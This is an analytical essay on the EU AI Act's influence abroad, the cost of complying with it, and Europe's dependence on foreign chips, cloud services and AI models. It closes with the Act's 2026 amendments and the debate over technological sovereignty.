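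A company's mention of the Act in a report is also weak evidence of how it behaves. Only 12.4% of all companies in the dataset have a policy requiring human oversight of AI. Even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU ones in areas such as strategy and board oversight, but the sample favours large companies, and large technology firms tend to have these anyway. The Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force when the researchers collected the data.

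*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, takes the same analysis as a sign that the Act could become the global default, because running separate systems may be too complex and risky. It also notes that some American companies released Europe-only versions of their products in response to earlier EU digital laws. A better test would compare the same product inside and outside the EU, before and after the Act's duties apply. If an applicant-ranking tool had no bias tests or human oversight in Chicago before the duties applied, and afterwards had the same ones there as in Milan, that would be good evidence of a Brussels effect.

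### One experiment among several

Crum proposes a different way to understand the Act's influence, using Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance". In this theory, several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and no central authority sets the rules. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what works. On this view, the EU is one participant that learns from other countries as well as influencing them.

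The Act's contents partly support Crum's view. Apart from the bans and a few transparency duties, the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the technical detail to later standards and codes. It also divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission, and Crum suggests that one of these methods may eventually matter more than the other. A foreign legislature can borrow a clear ban from such a law more easily than it can copy all of it.

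South Korea's selective borrowing fits experimentalism better than it fits the idea of a single global standard. But there is less evidence for experimentalism's prediction that governments will watch and learn from one another. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, all the EU states and China supported a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Governments can diverge in this way without learning much from each other. The theory is also hard to refute, since it allows for both convergence and lasting differences. Crum wrote before most of the Act applied and presents the argument as an assessment of what is likely, with the Brussels effect at one end of a spectrum.

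### The cost of exporting a product-safety law

Almada and Radu expected the Act to have a limited Brussels effect and worried about the approach it would spread. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety. Those methods treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that may injure its operator, but less well for a recruitment tool that slightly lowers older applicants' scores. Each rejection may look minor and have several possible causes, but thousands of employers using the tool could shut many people out of work.

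Other countries do not share the EU's legal constraint and could write laws that protect rights directly. Almada and Radu fear that some will copy the Act because they lack the technical expertise to design their own law. They also fear that companies and the public will take compliance with the Act as proof that a system respects rights. They criticise the EU's conduct in negotiations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council's draft treaty on AI started from principles such as dignity and equality. In November 2022 EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, and the draft instructions for the negotiations called for a treaty fully compatible with the AI Act.

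The danger from copied laws is small so far because few states have copied the Act. Switzerland plans to build on the Council of Europe treaty instead, which suggests governments still have an alternative. In a country with no rules for recruitment software, even an incomplete safety standard could protect job applicants better than they are protected now.

The concern is stronger where companies sell EU-compliant products outside the EU. Under the Act, some users of a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, but the vendor need not. A vendor that sells its EU-compliant software worldwide would therefore provide the technical documentation and logging abroad too. But a public employer in a country without a similar law could use the software without assessing its effect on applicants' rights.

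## Whether regulation helps or harms Europe's technological independence

ISPI has published more about Europe's dependence on foreign technology than about the AI Act. Debates on this dependence often merge the argument that the cost of complying with EU rules slows European companies with the separate argument that Europe depends on foreign chips, cloud services and models whatever its rules are. Lighter rules would make Europe more independent if the first argument is right, but would change little if the second is.

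### Competitiveness and autonomy in ISPI's work

Oscar Guinea, an economist at the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE, wrote a commentary for ISPI on the EU's motto of "open strategic autonomy". Guinea (2022) found the official definition vague enough to suit governments with different views and thought the EU's actions would define the term. His examples are mostly trade measures, such as the carbon levy on imports and the rules on foreign subsidies, and do not include the AI Act. A few months earlier, Guinea, Sharma and Zilli (2022), in *From market access to defensive trade*, had argued that such measures make the EU more inward-looking and also regulate foreign exporters. The AI Act also regulates foreign exporters but is not designed to reduce imports, since an American company that meets its requirements can sell as freely as a European one.

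In *Europe in the Age of Insecurity* (2024), the ISPI report edited by Colombo and Magri, the economist Lucia Tajoli argues that complete economic autonomy is impossible and even partial autonomy is very expensive, because Europe grew rich by specialising and trading. She also says, in one sentence, that the EU's regulatory role has "probably not helped European companies in the recent technology race". Of these ISPI texts, hers comes closest to the compliance-cost argument, but she is discussing EU regulation in general and gives no figure.

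In his chapter on AI in ISPI's *Liberi tutti?* (2026), Alessandro Aresu calls Europe a weak actor because it depends on American capabilities. He argues that European sovereignty in AI is impossible unless Europe attracts more talent, grows leading companies, raises more capital and gets its traditional industries to adopt the technology. He does not list regulation among the causes of Europe's weakness. A chapter on space law in the same volume does warn that regulation could hold back Europe's competitiveness.

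The volume's conclusion, by the former Italian prime minister Mario Monti, defends EU competition law. Monti argues that the Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft allowed Google and other start-ups to grow and later made Microsoft more open to collaboration. He was the commissioner responsible, so he is partly defending his own record. The decision may have made the market more competitive, but it is limited evidence that regulation helps Europe's technological independence, because the most successful company Monti names is American.

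### What compliance costs

According to the compliance-cost argument, a company must pay for testing, documentation and quality control before its first sale. Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies. Investors then prefer rivals in less regulated markets, those rivals grow faster, and European customers end up buying from them.

The Commission's 2021 proposal put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Together that is 5–9% of the system's value. But the study behind these figures, led by Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS, also estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up. This changes the result for small companies:

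| High-risk systems sold | Total cost | Share of their value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €202,000–345,000 | 119–203% |
| 10 | €283,000–475,000 | 17–28% |
| 100 | €1.1–1.8 million | 6–10% |

The calculation assumes that each system requires its own compliance work and that the company has no existing processes to build on. But a maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, and the Act allows the smallest companies to use a simplified one. The estimates also predate the Act's final text. They still support the claim that the burden falls unevenly.

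The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Members of the study's team replied that only a minority of AI systems would be high-risk and that careful developers already do much of the required work.

The best reply to the overall argument that regulation harms Europe's technological independence is that Europe's dependence predates the AI Act. Its share of chip production fell between 2005 and 2020, and American companies had already come to dominate its cloud market. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so they cannot have caused either development. American companies will also face the same duties when they sell in Europe.

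This reply only partly answers the argument. An American start-up can find its first thousand customers at home before it deals with the Act, while a European one usually starts in the regulated market. Investors may also hold back before duties apply, especially if nobody knows their final form, and a small company may find a changing requirement harder to plan for than a strict one. In AGCOM's *Rapporto del Comitato sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a report for Italy's communications authority, Renda himself writes of the Act's "phase of crisis" and asks whether it will remain unfinished.

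### Where Europe depends on others

The dependence argument is that leading AI requires very large investments, and the companies that can afford them are mostly American. Europeans buy these companies' chips and services, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation. Over time Europe has fewer alternatives, and a foreign company or government gains the power to raise prices or stop supply.

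The figures supporting this argument are stronger. IAI, the Rome institute, cites a January 2026 European Parliament resolution stating that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. IAI also finds that companies that were already dominant twenty years ago account for nearly 60% of EU research spending, while those founded after 1990 account for only 28%. Brussels Signal's *Europe's unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5–10% and reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

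Dependence takes a different form at each layer of the technology:

| Layer | Who could cut off supply | What the AI Act changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, through export controls; a war or blockade could also stop production in Taiwan | Nothing |
| Cloud | American providers, or the US government through sanctions | Very little, since its duties concern AI systems and models, not data centres |
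| Models | American developers or the US government | Developers must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, reduce risks; they need not keep supplying them |
| Data | A cloud provider that blocks access to stored data | Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data, wherever they store them |

Chips are the hardest dependence to reduce. Tajoli reports that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced ones and that the EU's share of world production capacity fell from 11.7% in 2005 to 7.2% in 2020. The EU wants 20% of world production by 2030, nearly three times its 2020 capacity share. If world output doubled by then, European output would have to grow more than fivefold. The 2023 Chips Act provided for €43 billion in spending, but Insisa notes in the IAI paper *Beyond the European Chips Act* that European auditors judged the current tools ineffective.

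The United States has used its position in this supply chain before. In 2016, as Aresu recounts, President Obama blocked a Chinese fund's €670 million purchase of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports that would have given Italy and nine other EU members largely free access while capping sales to the other 17. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, but the plan showed that the United States could divide the single market without any EU decision.

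No country makes advanced AI hardware alone. Aresu describes a single Nvidia computing rack that has 1.2 million components and depends on Taiwanese chip production and South Korean memory. European companies dominate the market for the machines that make chips, so Europe has some power to retaliate if a supplier cuts it off. Cutting off a customer can also backfire. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American export controls are helping China to develop its own chips, although Nvidia has an interest in selling there.

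American companies have a large lead in cloud computing, but the legal tools are better there. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European market, and European providers about 15%. A hospital that runs its software on one of these services may need months to move it. The EU's Data Act, a separate law that has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. Such rules can make Europe more independent without creating a European company the size of Amazon, provided that customers have a viable alternative.

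*AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) gives totals of 40 AI models for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. These match the Stanford AI Index's count of notable models from 2024, so they describe one year's output. Counting models also exaggerates the danger of losing access to foreign models, because some are open-weight, so users can download them and run them on their own computers. Nobody can recall a copy that a company in Turin has already installed, but the company would still rely on a foreign developer for improvements, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

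Europe has plenty of data, from hospital records to readings from factory machines, but its control over that data is limited. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. European data protection law limits such transfers, so a provider can face conflicting obligations. The AI Act does not resolve this conflict. Italy's preference for domestic data centres in public purchasing helps only if the operator is also outside US jurisdiction.

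### The events of 2026

The digital omnibus on AI was a response to the compliance-cost argument. The text that Parliament approved in June 2026 changes these dates:

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
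| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale in August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

It also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees. The new ban on sexual deepfakes also covers child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models stay on their original timetable.

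A European maker of recruitment software and its American competitor thus both gain sixteen months. The delay lowers costs for both and does little to change their relative positions. The extra relief for smaller companies is better targeted, because fixed costs burden them most, but none of these changes gives Europe more chips or computing capacity.

The delay may also harm the EU politically. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the EU's turn from regulation towards innovation as a response to legitimate fears of falling behind, but asked whether it would weaken the EU's credibility on digital rights. Monti makes a related criticism of another concession, the EU's decision to please Washington by removing a digital tax from the possible revenue sources for its next long-term budget. He considers this a voluntary surrender of autonomy. American pressure alone cannot explain the omnibus, however,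 because European companies and governments also asked for simpler rules.

The clearest test of the dependence argument came in the same month, when the Trump administration decided to restrict non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's most advanced models (da Empoli, 2026, *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica*). Da Empoli, an Italian economist, calls the shock understandable, especially for Europeans, who have no comparable models. Even a short restriction forces a company that has built a product on such a model to find a replacement and test everything again.

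Neither lighter nor stricter European rules would have prevented this decision, since the obstacle came from Washington. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but it gives nobody the power to make an American company supply a model. Da Empoli still warned against the "easy sirens" of technological sovereignty and asked for a rational approach to dependence, rather than for Europe to make everything itself.

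The Commission had already presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June. According to *Cinque anni di sovranità tecnologica in Italia e in Europa* (Bosco, 2026), it gives the EU its first formal definition of technological sovereignty and four coordinated instruments, including a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a strategy for open-source software. The package addresses the right layers, but Parliament and the Council must approve the two acts, and new factories and data centres will take years to build after that. The open-source strategy could work sooner as a response to a sudden loss of access.

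Petroni (2026), in *La sovranità europea dell'AI si gioca anche nelle fabbriche*, reports that the leaders of all 27 member states held an informal meeting on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Such meetings set political priorities but cannot pass laws. Petroni's title presents factories as part of the contest for European sovereignty, and later that month Conte (2026), in *Industrial AI, viene prima lo sviluppo o l'adozione?*, described a blueprint for industrial AI meant to strengthen both competitiveness and sovereignty. This emphasis suits Italy's manufacturing economy and meets one of Aresu's conditions, that traditional industries adopt AI. But a factory that becomes more productive by adopting an American system also becomes more dependent, unless it can replace that system later.

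### Building capacity or choosing suppliers

Those who want Europe to build more of its own technology can cite the events of June 2026 to argue that, if a government can withdraw a model for political reasons, even a somewhat weaker European model is useful as a reserve. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let middle powers influence, develop and deploy AI in line with their own interests. South Korea shows how far a smaller economy can get with strong electronics and memory chip industries. In 2025 it secured 260,000 advanced Nvidia processors, far more than Germany obtained through Deutsche Telekom.

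But the Korean deal is also a large purchase from an American company. Aresu observes that Nvidia presents itself as a dispenser of sovereignty by promoting the idea that every country should produce its own AI. He expects Nvidia's growing sales in Europe to deepen European dependence until Europe has more autonomy. A publicly funded Italian data centre full of Nvidia chips would give Italian researchers more computing power and protect them from a foreign cloud provider, but not from an American export ban.

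Others therefore treat sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's ability to decide independently about AI. According to Santucci's *Per una vera sovranità digitale* (2026), ECIPE, Guinea's institute, advised the EU in October to reconsider how it judges risk if it wants real digital autonomy. This is close to Tajoli's view that resilience comes from open markets and a wide range of partners. But this approach requires several good suppliers. For advanced AI chips, Europe's main alternative to Nvidia is AMD, which is also American and subject to the same export controls.

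The most sceptical view is that digital sovereignty is the wrong goal. CSDS (2025), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, warns that pursuing it may rest on a misunderstanding of what competitiveness requires, given the EU's limited resources. Governments cannot also spend the money they use to copy American cloud services on helping companies use AI well. This is a serious objection to self-sufficiency, and the gap between €43 billion and one year's American spending of $650 billion supports it. The objection is much weaker against limited safeguards, which cost far less.

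In her chapter on defence in the 2024 ISPI report, Sonia Lucarelli distinguishes between autonomy as emancipation from the United States and autonomy as an insurance policy, which keeps the alliance but prepares for American withdrawal. She does not apply this to AI, but the second meaning suits it well. A regional health service could use the best American model for everyday work, keep a tested open-weight model on European-owned servers, and require both to read the same file formats. If Washington cut off access to the American model, the service would lose some quality, but its hospitals could keep working.
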